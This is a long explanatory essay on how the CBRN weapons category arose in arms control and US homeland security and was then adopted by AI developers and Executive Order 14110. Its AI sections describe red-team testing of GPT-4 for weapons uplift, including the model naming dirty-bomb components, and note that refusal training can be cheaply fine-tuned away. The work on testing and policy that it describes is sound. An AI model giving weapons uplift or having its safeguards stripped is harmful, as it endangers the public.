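# CBRN as a category of AI risk: its origins in arms control and homeland security, and its effects

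## The four weapon types and the 1948 definition of mass destruction

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Soldiers, diplomats and emergency planners use the term for a group of weapons, the materials that go into them and incidents that involve either. In the 2020s, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, adopted CBRN as the name for the risk that a model might help someone make or use such a weapon. They kept all four categories, but most of the testing they have published concerns biology, with less on chemistry and far less on nuclear and radiological weapons. The capabilities of language models explain only some of this pattern, because AI developers inherited a grouping that diplomats created about eighty years ago for their own reasons.

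### Four ways of doing harm

A chemical weapon injures or kills by poisoning people with a gas, a liquid or a fine spray. The best-known terrorist case is the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin. More than a dozen people died and thousands went to hospital. Aum had money, trained chemists and its own plant, but the sarin it produced was still impure, which suggests that making such a weapon takes more than written instructions.

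A biological weapon uses a bacterium, a virus or another disease-causing organism, or a toxin that an organism makes. The harm it can do depends largely on whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax generally doesn't, and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. A contagious agent could keep spreading long after the attack and far from it. The other three weapon types can't spread this way, which is why worst-case estimates for biological weapons include a pandemic. Toxins fall between biological and chemical weapons, and the international treaties against both cover them.

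A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and it kills by blast, heat and radiation. The single bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. People often confuse it with a nuclear weapon because both involve radiation. If a "dirty bomb" scattered the radioactive source from a hospital's radiotherapy machine across a city square, the explosion would be an ordinary chemical one, and the blast would probably cause most of the immediate deaths. The radioactivity would add contamination, fear and a long clean-up. The hospital source could not produce a nuclear explosion because it isn't fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives a rough idea of the scale.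 Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, four people died, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 for contamination.

Diplomats have made the same distinction. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Radiological weapons* (1982) applies the term to the dispersal of radioactive substances "independently of nuclear explosions". A draft treaty text from 1983 was narrower, covering only devices and materials specifically designed for the purpose. Under that wording, an attack on a nuclear power station would not count, however much radioactivity it released.

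| Weapon | What causes the harm | Plausible scale | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Toxic action on the body | A few to thousands of casualties, mostly near the release | Skill in making and spreading the agent, then material in quantity |
| Biological | Infection, or a toxin | A few deaths; with a contagious agent, possibly a pandemic | Skill, much of it hands-on laboratory experience |
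| Radiological | Radiation from scattered material | Usually few deaths, but wide and costly contamination | Material |
| Nuclear | Blast, heat and radiation from a nuclear explosion | Tens of thousands of deaths or more from one weapon | Material, since states guard fissile uranium and plutonium |

The last column is a rough judgement. Specialists disagree about how much of the difficulty in biology comes from the need for hands-on practice and how much a patient beginner could overcome with good instructions. The column matters for AI risk because a model can pass on knowledge and may be able to coach someone through a skill, but it can't supply materials such as plutonium.

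AI developers express this through the idea of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. A simple uplift study gives two groups of novices the same task, lets one group use the model and compares the results. If the model only repeats what is already in an encyclopaedia, the uplift is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. In red-teaming, experts instead try to draw harmful help or behaviour out of a model. This can show what the model will produce under pressure, but not, by itself, how much difference that help would make.

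Developers then compare such results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold might be the ability to guide a person with a basic science degree through making a known weapon. The thresholds are part of a safety framework, a published policy that names risk categories and sets thresholds and safeguards for them. The early choice of categories affects which experts a company hires and whether two quite different weapons fall under the same threshold.

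### Why the 1945 declaration went beyond the atomic bomb

The grouping goes back to 15 November 1945, when President Truman read a joint declaration to reporters at the White House, with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, beside him (Truman Library, 1945). Nearly all of the declaration concerns atomic energy. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same, but withheld detailed information on industrial production until there were enforceable safeguards. They also proposed a United Nations commission whose tasks would include the elimination of "atomic weapons and of all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction".

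Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the US government's wartime research office, helped draft the declaration. He later recalled that the wording covered more than the atomic bomb because of biological warfare. His recollection alone can't establish what three governments meant, but it fits the rest of the document. In their third point, the leaders warned of "other weapons, or of new methods of warfare" that might threaten civilisation as gravely as the military use of atomic energy, though they didn't name any.

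Ten weeks later, the United Nations backed the phrase in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), which the General Assembly passed on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none. The Assembly copied the declaration's list of tasks almost word for word and gave them to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's mandate therefore extended beyond atomic weapons to other "major weapons", but nobody said which ones.

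### A definition for dividing the work

This became a practical problem in 1947, when the Security Council set up a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, to work on reducing ordinary weapons and armed forces. The first item in the UN Security Council's *Plan of work adopted by the Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1947) concerned which armaments fell within the new commission's jurisdiction. To settle that, the commission had to know which weapons belonged to the first body.

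The United States proposed a definition of weapons of mass destruction. According to the French text of the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments' report, *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), the American reason was that the commission needed one to determine which weapons came within its competence. The commission made the division of labour explicit in the general principles it adopted on the same day as the definition, where it assumed that the Atomic Energy Commission would make proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and the other weapons of mass destruction.

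The delegates could have defined weapons of mass destruction by their effect alone. In TIME's short news item *Armaments*, the US adviser Franklin Lindsay suggests covering any invention "capable of destroying life and property on the scale of a plague", or of an earthquake, flood or famine. This fits what "mass destruction" seems to mean. But the two commissions would have had to argue about scale for each weapon, and a large enough fleet of ordinary bombers might have qualified.

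What the commission adopted on 12 August 1948 was mostly a list. The former UN disarmament official Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, finds it odd that the definition came from the body in charge of conventional arms. Given the purpose it is less odd than it looks, because the commission was defining these weapons in order to exclude them from its own work. It put four things on the far side of the line:

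- "Atomic explosive weapons". The word "explosive" confines this clause to weapons that work by a nuclear explosion, and leaves other hostile uses of radioactivity to the next one.
- "Radioactive material weapons". These are what people now call radiological weapons, as the United Nations Disarmament Yearbook (1985) explains. The yearbook adds that none were known to exist even then, so the commission had listed a possibility.
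- "Lethal chemical and biological weapons". The French version makes plain that "lethal" applies to both: it speaks of biological and chemical weapons capable of causing death. On an ordinary reading, tear gas falls outside.
- "Any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" with the atomic bomb or with anything else on the list.

The definition therefore contains two tests. A listed weapon qualifies because of its type, however many people it would kill. A new weapon qualifies only if its destructive effect is comparable with that of the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons. This threshold is unclear, because a radiological device might harm only a few dozen people, far fewer than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Weapons that armies already had in 1948 were excluded unless they were on the list. The definition therefore left out incendiary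 bombs, which had killed tens of thousands of people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945.

The Soviet Union voted against the resolution. Its delegate had opposed the American proposal since September 1947, arguing that the split between atomic and conventional weapons was artificial and would lead the commission into a dead end. He also argued that the proposal went against an Assembly resolution of December 1946, which the Soviets read as closely linking general disarmament with a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union wanted states to prohibit the use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any at the time, so both sides had an interest in what the agenda covered.

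The American delegate replied that atomic energy needed separate treatment because the process that produces energy from the atom also produces the explosive for a bomb, so any system of control would have to cover both. This is a decent argument for giving atomic energy its own commission, but it doesn't explain why the same commission should handle nerve gas or plague. Those weapons were included because the leaders of 1945 had added a broad phrase to a declaration about the atom, and the commission of 1948 then had to define that phrase.

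The UN Security Council did not deal with the commission's report until October 1949, fourteen months after the vote, according to its *Armaments* (1949). Both commissions had ceased to exist by the end of 1952, but their boundary line stayed in use.

### Reaffirmation in 1977

Doubts about the radiological part of the definition came early. In 1969 Malta raised radiological warfare at the General Assembly, which asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to consider controls on it. Zaleski recounts that in 1970 the conference endorsed the conclusion of a Dutch working paper that such warfare did not seem to have much practical or arms control significance. The Soviet Union and the United States nevertheless agreed on the main elements of a radiological weapons treaty in 1979. Negotiators in Geneva worked on it for the next decade without success, partly because Sweden and others also wanted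 to deal with attacks on nuclear installations.

The clause about future weapons caused a bigger argument. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a general ban on new weapons of mass destruction that would apply even while they were still being researched. Its candidates included infrasound weapons that would damage internal organs and genetic weapons that would affect heredity. Western governments didn't want to ban weapons that nobody could yet describe. They preferred a specific, verifiable agreement for each new weapon as it appeared, and they thought some of the supposedly new weapons already fell under existing categories.

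In 1977 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution for each camp. The Western one, *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1977), reaffirmed the 1948 definition and set it out in full. In committee, 80 states voted for it, none voted against, and 35 abstained, including the Soviet Union. The Assembly adopted it on 12 December by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions. Support was wide but well short of consensus, and an Assembly resolution of this sort doesn't bind states as a treaty would. Western states also used the resolution to argue against an open-ended ban, since the 1948 definition gave them a definite list of weapons to offer instead.

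Within three years a government used it that way. When Sweden suggested that a radiological weapons treaty might deal with particle-beam weapons, the Netherlands replied that they belonged in a separate discussion, because the 1948 definition did not cover them. In 1981 experts told the negotiators that they knew of no new weapons of mass destruction, and that whether any were possible remained controversial. By then diplomats had discussed the clause on future weapons at length but had not added any weapons to the list.

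### Six families of definition

Many other definitions came into use alongside the UN's, especially in the United States. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University collected the official definitions in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012) and sorted them into six groups. Some define the weapons by type, some by the harm they can do, and one by both.

Three cases show how the definitions differ: a dirty bomb that kills a handful of people, a pressure-cooker bomb that also kills a handful, and a cyberattack that kills thousands, for example by disabling hospitals and emergency services. The left-hand column lists Carus's families of definitions. The verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a few are open to dispute.

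| A weapon of mass destruction is... | Dirty bomb, few deaths | Pressure-cooker bomb | Cyberattack, thousands of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon | No | No | No |
| a CBRN weapon | Yes | No | No |
| a CBRN weapon or an explosive (CBRNE) | Yes | Yes | No |
| a CBRN weapon capable of mass destruction or mass casualties | Probably not | No | No |
| any weapon capable of mass destruction or mass casualties | Probably not | No | Yes |
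| a weapon of mass destruction or mass "effect", which includes severe disruption | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |

The dirty bomb is the hardest weapon to classify. It qualifies if the definition only lists radiological weapons. If the definition also requires a weapon to be "capable" of causing mass casualties, a dirty bomb barely qualifies, if at all, depending on how that word is read, since a device that killed five people might have killed more in other circumstances. It does qualify under "mass effect", because contaminating a city centre is disruptive whether or not many people die. Anyone who thinks radiological weapons belong in CBRN therefore has to rely on the list or on disruption, because the number of deaths usually won't support including them.

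A pressure-cooker bomb counts as a weapon of mass destruction only under definitions that include explosives. US prosecutors used such a definition after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when they charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. A definition this wide helps prosecutors bring a serious charge for a serious attack, but it is much less useful for singling out the weapons that could kill on an exceptional scale.

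The cyberattack does far more harm than the other two cases put together, but every definition based purely on weapon type excludes it. The 1948 text, which is otherwise closest to the plain CBRN family, might cover it. Malicious code is certainly a weapon "developed in the future" relative to 1948, and thousands of deaths would be comparable to what some of the listed weapons can cause. It is unclear whether deaths from a failed hospital network are a "destructive effect" in the sense the delegates meant, and they left no guidance on that.

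Carus favoured the 1948 definition, which diplomats had by then used for more than sixty years. AI developers use a similar grouping. They generally treat cyberattacks as a separate risk with its own thresholds and keep radiological weapons under CBRN, though one would expect the reverse if the grouping were based on likely deaths.

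## How counter-terrorism and homeland security changed the category

While diplomats argued about "mass destruction", soldiers used shorter names for much the same weapons, mainly in training and for protective equipment. *The Vocabulary of Terror*, Cahill's emergency planner's guide to the terms, lists two of them, ABC (atomic, biological and chemical) and NBC (nuclear, biological and chemical). ABC was the early Cold War term. "Nuclear" gradually replaced "atomic" after hydrogen bombs were developed in the 1950s, though the German armed forces still use the term ABC defence.

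Neither acronym has an R, although the diplomats' 1948 list had included radiological weapons. In the 1950s American officials also used CBR, for chemical, biological and radiological warfare, and a House of Representatives committee published a report on "CBR" research in 1959. But NBC became the standard military term. Leaving out radiological weapons made sense because armies weren't fielding them, and troops who trained for nuclear fallout were already learning to cope with radiation.

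The R came back because of terrorism. An army gains little by contaminating ground it may have to cross, but contamination and fear may be all a terrorist wants. Cahill links the new interest in dirty bombs to the rise of terrorists without state backing. The military term changed over several years, and no single order seems to have settled it. The US forces' joint manual on the subject had NBC in its title in 2000 and CBRN in its next edition, in 2008. *Review of CBRN Medical and Operational Terminologies in NATO CBRN Publications* (Kelley and Curling, 2016) compared twelve NATO documents, all of which used CBRN as the working term. It also found that NATO had left more than 80 per cent of the terms and definitions in those documents unstandardised.

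The change came earlier among terrorism specialists and can reasonably be dated to 1998. In October of that year, Congress created an advisory panel, usually called the Gilmore Commission after its chairman, Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, to assess how well the country could respond to terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The panel's official title used the older phrase, but its *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999) wrote about "CBRN terrorism". The report also described WMD as the more common term, so CBRN was in current use by the end of 1999 but had not yet replaced it.

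The term CBRNE, which adds explosives, followed within a few years. The US Army activated a headquarters with CBRNE in its name in October 2004. According to Cahill, emergency managers like the longer acronym because it covers everything they might have to deal with.

### From arsenals to small groups

In the early 1990s the Pentagon worried mostly about states. A programme it launched in 1993 dealt with countries that had no nuclear weapons but might use chemical or biological ones against American troops. Concern about terrorists and such weapons had been growing for two decades or more, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway made it acute.

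US Department of Health and Human Services spending on this kind of work rose from $7 million in the 1996 fiscal year to about $160 million in 1999, according to the General Accounting Office's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), which describes the threat itself as uncertain.

RAND's *Gilmore Commission* page explains that the panel looked at all levels of government but especially at states and localities, whose firefighters, police and hospitals would respond first. This focus changed the category's purpose. The delegates of 1948 had used their list to divide work between two commissions, whereas the panel needed a list of incidents that a city should prepare for.

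Its members had two objections to "weapons of mass destruction". First, they argued that only nuclear weapons destroy many structures, since a nerve agent leaves buildings standing. They thought "weapons of mass casualties" might be more accurate for the others. Second, they judged that smaller attacks were more probable in the near term than catastrophic ones, and that a device with few victims could still do severe economic, political or psychological damage. A dirty bomb is a good example of such a device.

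The panel also extended CBRN beyond weapons to include attacks on industrial chemical plants, in which the attacker releases chemicals already on site. Its definition of terrorism excluded sabotage by a foreign government's own agents, but the members conceded that this distinction would not matter to responders. Casualties of a chlorine release need the same decontamination whoever caused it.

The panel read the relevant statutes as excluding cyberterrorism from its mandate, but thought the subject so closely related that it promised to cover it in later reports.

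### What counted in American law

Congress had meanwhile written a definition for prosecutors in section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code, which dates from 1994 and makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) sets out the section's current wording. A weapon qualifies if it is designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, if it involves a biological agent or toxin, or if it is designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. Any "destructive device" also qualifies, which includes bombs, grenades, mines and most guns with a bore of more than half an inch.

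The statute has no minimum number of victims. Under it, both a hand grenade and a poison device meant for one person are weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors have applied this broad definition freely. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) gives examples including the Oklahoma City truck bomb of 1995, the "shoe bomber" Richard Reid and a man who bought hydrogen peroxide and nail polish remover to make explosives.

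Two years after the criminal statute, Congress defined "weapon of mass destruction" differently in the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici Act, a 1996 law to help cities train for an attack. This definition covers chemicals, disease organisms and radiation but does not mention explosives, and it requires that the weapon be intended or able to harm "a significant number of people".

The Defense Department had its own definition of weapons of mass destruction, which it first adopted in 1961. In the mid-1990s its dictionary treated the term as arms control vocabulary and defined it as weapons capable of a high order of destruction or of killing large numbers of people, which could be nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological. In 1998 the department added high explosives to the list. The change was understandable after the attacks of the previous few years, since the bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 168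 people, many more than the sarin in Tokyo.

The definition became a practical problem in January 2005, when the department gave Strategic Command, which was in charge of US nuclear forces, the lead role in combating weapons of mass destruction. Insurgents in Iraq were then killing American soldiers with car bombs and roadside bombs, which the Pentagon had assigned to a separate task force. Under the dictionary's definition, a large enough car bomb was Strategic Command's responsibility too. The definition was meant to identify a specialised mission, but it now overlapped with the most common form of attack in the war.

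The department took explosives out of its definition again in 2009. The revised version, which Franklin quotes, covers CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties".

| US definition of a weapon of mass destruction | Radiological weapons | High explosives | Test of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law, 1994 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Defense Department, mid-1990s | Yes | No | High destruction or many deaths |
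| Nunn-Lugar-Domenici Act, 1996 | Yes | No | Harm to "a significant number" |
| Defense Department, 1998 | Yes | Yes | High destruction or many deaths |
| Defense Department, 2009 | Yes | No | High destruction or mass casualties |

Criminal law never had the test of scale that the military kept throughout in defining WMD. This matters because investigators and prosecutors deal with most of the real cases. *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* (Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2021) cites cases in which the FBI and the Justice Department describe crude ricin, often little more than mashed castor beans, as a WMD threat. None of these could plausibly have caused mass casualties. At the opposite extreme, the glossary of the Central Intelligence Agency's 2004 report on Iraq, quoted by Enemark, did not count a single chemical or biological artillery shell as a WMD because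 the damage would be too limited.

Both agencies had good reasons for their approach. A prosecutor looks at the material in order to stop a ricin maker before anyone dies. Quantity matters to an intelligence agency assessing an arsenal. But a member of Congress who hears both agencies talk about WMD may well think they mean the same thing.

### The homeland security office and its end

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States built permanent organisations around the category. Congress had already begun to fund National Guard teams that help local authorities identify a chemical, biological or radiological release, and by 2009 it had called for 57 of them. The new Department of Homeland Security started a network of air samplers for biological agents in 2003 and an office for detecting nuclear and radioactive material in 2005. These programmes were separate and had their own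 specialists, as one would expect given the differences between the weapons.

In 2017 the department merged the nuclear detection office with much of its health office to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress wrote into law in December 2018. Although the office's name uses the diplomats' phrase "weapons of mass destruction", its mission is based on the planners' list, CBRN. In HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*, a group of committee leaders describe that mission as planning for, detecting and protecting against the importation and use of CBRN materials. They were worried by a newspaper report that the department had quietly cut back several related programmes. The office also wrote the department's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats.

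The office's future was never secure, as its authorisation ran for only five years. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reports that hundreds of employees faced losing their jobs when the authorisation lapsed that December. The office stayed open past the deadline without a long-term renewal, but Federal News Network reported the following year that it had lost a tenth of its staff. A bill to extend the authorisation, U.S. Congress' *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026), went to committee in February 2026.

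Congress then closed the office, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026). Coyle, who writes a specialist blog on chemical security, reports that the department's spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year dispersed the office's functions, money and staff to other parts of the department. A civil service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary who ran it. Coyle thinks Congress needs to rewrite the older statute, which still describes the office as it was.

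His assessment of the break-up is mixed. He thinks it makes sense to move the radiation detectors at ports to the customs agency that operates the ports, and the training to the federal emergency management agency, which already runs most of the department's courses. But the department loses influence, because a coordinator carries less weight than an assistant secretary. On this account, the main benefit of a combined office was political, because it made a senior official responsible for requesting money for both port detectors and training courses, even though the two can run well separately.

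### Enemark's case for dropping "WMD"

The strategist Christian Enemark had argued in 2011 that the grouping was not just untidy but dangerous. His target was WMD in the sense of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons taken together, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The three types differ greatly in how people make and deliver them, in how predictable and lethal they are, and in what anyone can do after an attack.
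2. Only nuclear weapons are reliably massively destructive. Biological weapons might be, but probably won't be in a given attack. Chemical weapons are closer to conventional ones.
3. When officials use one name for all three, they and their audiences lose sight of these differences.
4. The confusion leads to bad policy on deterrence, defence and the spread of weapons.
5. Governments could drop the term without losing anything of value, so they should.

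The first premise is hard to dispute. The evidence for the second is strong in the case of chemical weapons. Gas accounted for less than one per cent of battle deaths in the First World War, and Enemark notes that conventional bombing killed about 25,000 people in Dresden in two days.

Enemark's argument is weaker for biology. He mainly disputes a 1993 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, that an anthrax attack on a city like Washington could kill up to three million people, more than a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would. He points out that the agency admitted to "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", which is a fair criticism of the number. But the lack of data on large biological attacks also makes them hard to rule out, and anthrax, which isn't contagious, is not the worst case. Enemark acknowledges that smallpox is contagious and usually can't be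 treated after infection, but adds that it would be very hard to obtain. A reader who gives weight to a small chance of a pandemic will want biological weapons near the top of any list, next to nuclear ones.

Enemark relies most on the 2003 invasion of Iraq for the third and fourth premises. Most governments believed that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, but there was no evidence that it had nuclear ones. American officials spoke of "the WMD threat", and a 2004 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, concluded that treating the two as a single threat had distorted the debate over the costs and benefits of war. Enemark adds that the invasion would have been harder to justify if officials had described the threat precisely. That may be true, but a government determined to go to war could have found other words, and a better acronym would not have stopped President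 Bush from talking about a "mushroom cloud".

Enemark fears that the shared label makes chemical weapons look more valuable than they are to governments that want a way to deter a nuclear power. The label also helps nuclear powers claim a right to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a chemical or biological attack. He doubts that threats of nuclear retaliation would work against an attacker who can stay hidden. The US government took seven years to identify a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, even though the letters came with notes announcing what they were.

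His most concrete point is about defence. Military response units can detect a chemical agent, decontaminate people and treat them. After a secret release of a disease, nobody calls such a unit, because nobody knows that an attack has happened. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh sect put salmonella on salad bars in an Oregon town, and 751 people fell ill. Investigators took more than a year to connect the outbreak to the sect. In such a case, defence depends first on doctors, nurses and pathologists noticing something odd.

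### Carus and the treaties

Enemark was partly answering Seth Carus, whose survey of definitions first appeared in 2006. Carus thought it was probably too late to abandon the term, because Americans used it constantly in politics and, more importantly, because it appears in arms control treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar clause for the ocean floor. Neither treaty defines the phrase. Carus argued that the negotiators understood it in the sense the UN commission had adopted in 1948, and found it "inconceivable" that they thought it could mean anything anyone liked.

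Enemark replied that the term "WMD" is redundant in agreements that spell out what it means and vague in those that don't, because the 1948 definition has an open-ended clause about future weapons. He suggested it was unclear whether states may put biological or chemical weapons in space. He thought that writing "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons" into the treaties would improve them.

Carus's argument is stronger than Enemark's. The open clause in the 1948 definition makes its limits uncertain, but the definition explicitly names lethal chemical and biological weapons, so it settles Enemark's example. Enemark's substitute would also change the law instead of clarifying it, because both treaties would stop covering radiological weapons and any future weapon of comparable effect. But Carus doesn't show that anyone outside treaty law needs the term, including health departments and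 police forces, which don't have to interpret the Outer Space Treaty.

Carus seems to have become more open to change. He co-wrote the 2021 strategy article with Mauroni and two others, and they allow that the term might need to be "expanded, supplemented, or just go away". They say they differ on the precise answer, so this may not be Carus's own preference. They still think the phrase is valuable to diplomats, and they expect bureaucratic inertia to preserve it.

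### Which objections apply to CBRN

Enemark's complaint about exaggeration does not apply to the term CBRN, at least in principle, because the letters describe materials without implying how many people will die. The Gilmore Commission liked the term for this reason. In practice, CBRN keeps some of the meaning of WMD. Franklin finds that US agencies treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as near-synonyms, and warns that this can mislead first responders and politicians about what the country's defences can do.

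The vagueness objection is also much weaker against CBRN, because CBRN is a closed list. Some borderline cases remain uncertain, such as an attack on a chemical plant or a natural epidemic. Whether natural epidemics count affects budgets. Mauroni and colleagues describe health agencies using the threat of bioterrorism to ask for money, and a Pentagon programme set up for warfare agents that increasingly pays for research on natural disease.

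The objection to lumping unlike things together applies fully to CBRN, and arguably with more force than to Enemark's original target, because CBRN also groups radiological weapons with nuclear ones. The grouping makes some sense for emergency services, since cordons, protective clothing and decontamination are useful after both a chemical release and a dirty bomb. These measures help much less after a nuclear explosion, and hardly at all in an epidemic that nobody has yet recognised as an attack.

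A shared approach suits prevention least. Enemark criticises the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement of 2003 under which states intercept shipments of WMD and related materials, for applying a nuclear method to biology. Guards, customs officers and radiation detectors can stop someone who needs plutonium or a stolen radiotherapy source. But most biological agents occur in nature and in many laboratories, and much of what a biological attacker needs is a biologist's knowledge and skill, which port detectors cannot find.

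## How CBRN became a category of AI risk

AI developers and US officials adopted the CBRN grouping between March 2023 and June 2024. The wording varied between documents and sometimes within a single document. Even documents that name all four weapon types tend to concentrate on biology.

### The GPT-4 system card

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of what the model could do and what had worried its testers. The section on the "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons" covers "nuclear, radiological, biological, and chemical weapons". It uses the arms control word "proliferators" but not the acronym CBRN, and a footnote cites NATO's definition of proliferation, which names the same four types of weapon. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...*, suggested that this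 might be the first time anyone had cited NATO's definition in announcing a Silicon Valley product.

OpenAI had started recruiting outside testers in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50. It looked for people in thirteen fields, including chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. Gaulkin tracked some of them down. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how states might enter conflicts unintentionally, spent about ten hours on the model and looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of military data. Other testers had expertise in chemical weapons or in verifying states' nuclear warheads. Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at OpenAI, was credited with the testing on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. None of the testers Gaulkin contacted would describe the specific tests.

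OpenAI said it tested for weapons risks because a language model can have both commercial and military uses. It said it chose the thirteen fields partly because of risks already observed in AI systems and partly because users were increasingly interested in applying models there. Neither reason obviously explains why it included nuclear weapons. The company also admitted that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

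The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours. They thought it would help people without scientific training most. Their published examples come from chemistry, biology and radiological weapons. The model could name the basic components of a dirty bomb, but its multi-step instructions tended to be vague or inaccurate, and it repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. None of the examples clearly concerns a nuclear explosive, so the card gives readers very little information about nuclear weapons, one of the four areas OpenAI tested.

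### July 2023: radiological but not nuclear

Four months later, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the text of the promises, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their new models and to pay particular attention to "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways in which AI systems can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

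Nuclear weapons are missing from that list, which is odd because they are far deadlier than radiological weapons. The document doesn't explain the omission or name its drafters. They may have used "radiological" loosely to cover anything radioactive, thought that no small group could build a nuclear weapon even with a chatbot's help, or left nuclear weapons out by mistake.

The general reason for the testing was national security. The commitment names biology first, in the phrase "bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), noted that the accompanying fact sheet singled out biosecurity and cybersecurity as among the most significant risks.

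### OpenAI adopts the acronym

OpenAI began using "CBRN" as a label in late October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In a 26 October update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) described the same GPT-4 tests again, now under the heading "CBRN". Much of the passage repeats the system card almost word for word, but the acronym replaces the list of four weapon types in the sentence about what proliferators might want.

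By then the four types had also become a checklist for testing other products. OpenAI reported that it had tested its image generator, DALL-E 3, for pictures and diagrams that might help someone make or obtain a CBRN weapon. The testers found minimal risk, because the images were inaccurate, the model refused some requests, and a weapon takes much more than a diagram. OpenAI said the testing was part of keeping its July promises, although those promises hadn't mentioned nuclear weapons.

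OpenAI had not yet settled on the label. The same update lists the risks that the company's planned safety framework would track, including "chemical and biological threats" in one place and "CBRN" in another. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced the team responsible for this work, spelled out all four types. On 6 December the head of that team, Aleksander Mądry, presented CBRN to a US Senate forum as one of four priority areas. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) argued for measuring catastrophic risks instead of speculating about them, but didn't say why these weapons formed one area.

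### What Executive Order 14110 did with the term

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four days after the date on OpenAI's update. The order gave CBRN a formal place in US policy on AI. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The most important use is in a definition. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a class of "dual-use foundation models". To belong to it, a model had to meet several conditions:

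- it was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and could be used in many contexts;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training;
- it performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The other two were powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control. The order joined the weapon types with "or", so help with any one of them would have been enough. A model that was dangerous only in biology would therefore also have qualified if the order had named only biological weapons.

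A model still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that anyone with access to a trained model can often remove such safeguards with a little extra training, costing a few hundred dollars. He read the three examples as national security risks, which is how the order presents them.

Elsewhere the order assigned work, and there the list of weapons varied with the task.

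| Provision of the order | Weapon types it names |
|---|---|
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | All four |
| Evaluation tools from the Department of Energy | Nuclear, biological and chemical |
| Companies' reports on their own red-teaming, until official guidance existed | Biological |
| Report from the Department of Homeland Security | All four, "with a particular focus on biological weapons" |
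| Security reviews of government data before release | All four |

The Department of Energy had to develop tools for testing whether a model's output might amount to a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threat. This list was a minimum, and it didn't name radiological weapons, though "nonproliferation" could cover them. The requirement first gave the department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, a role in testing AI models.

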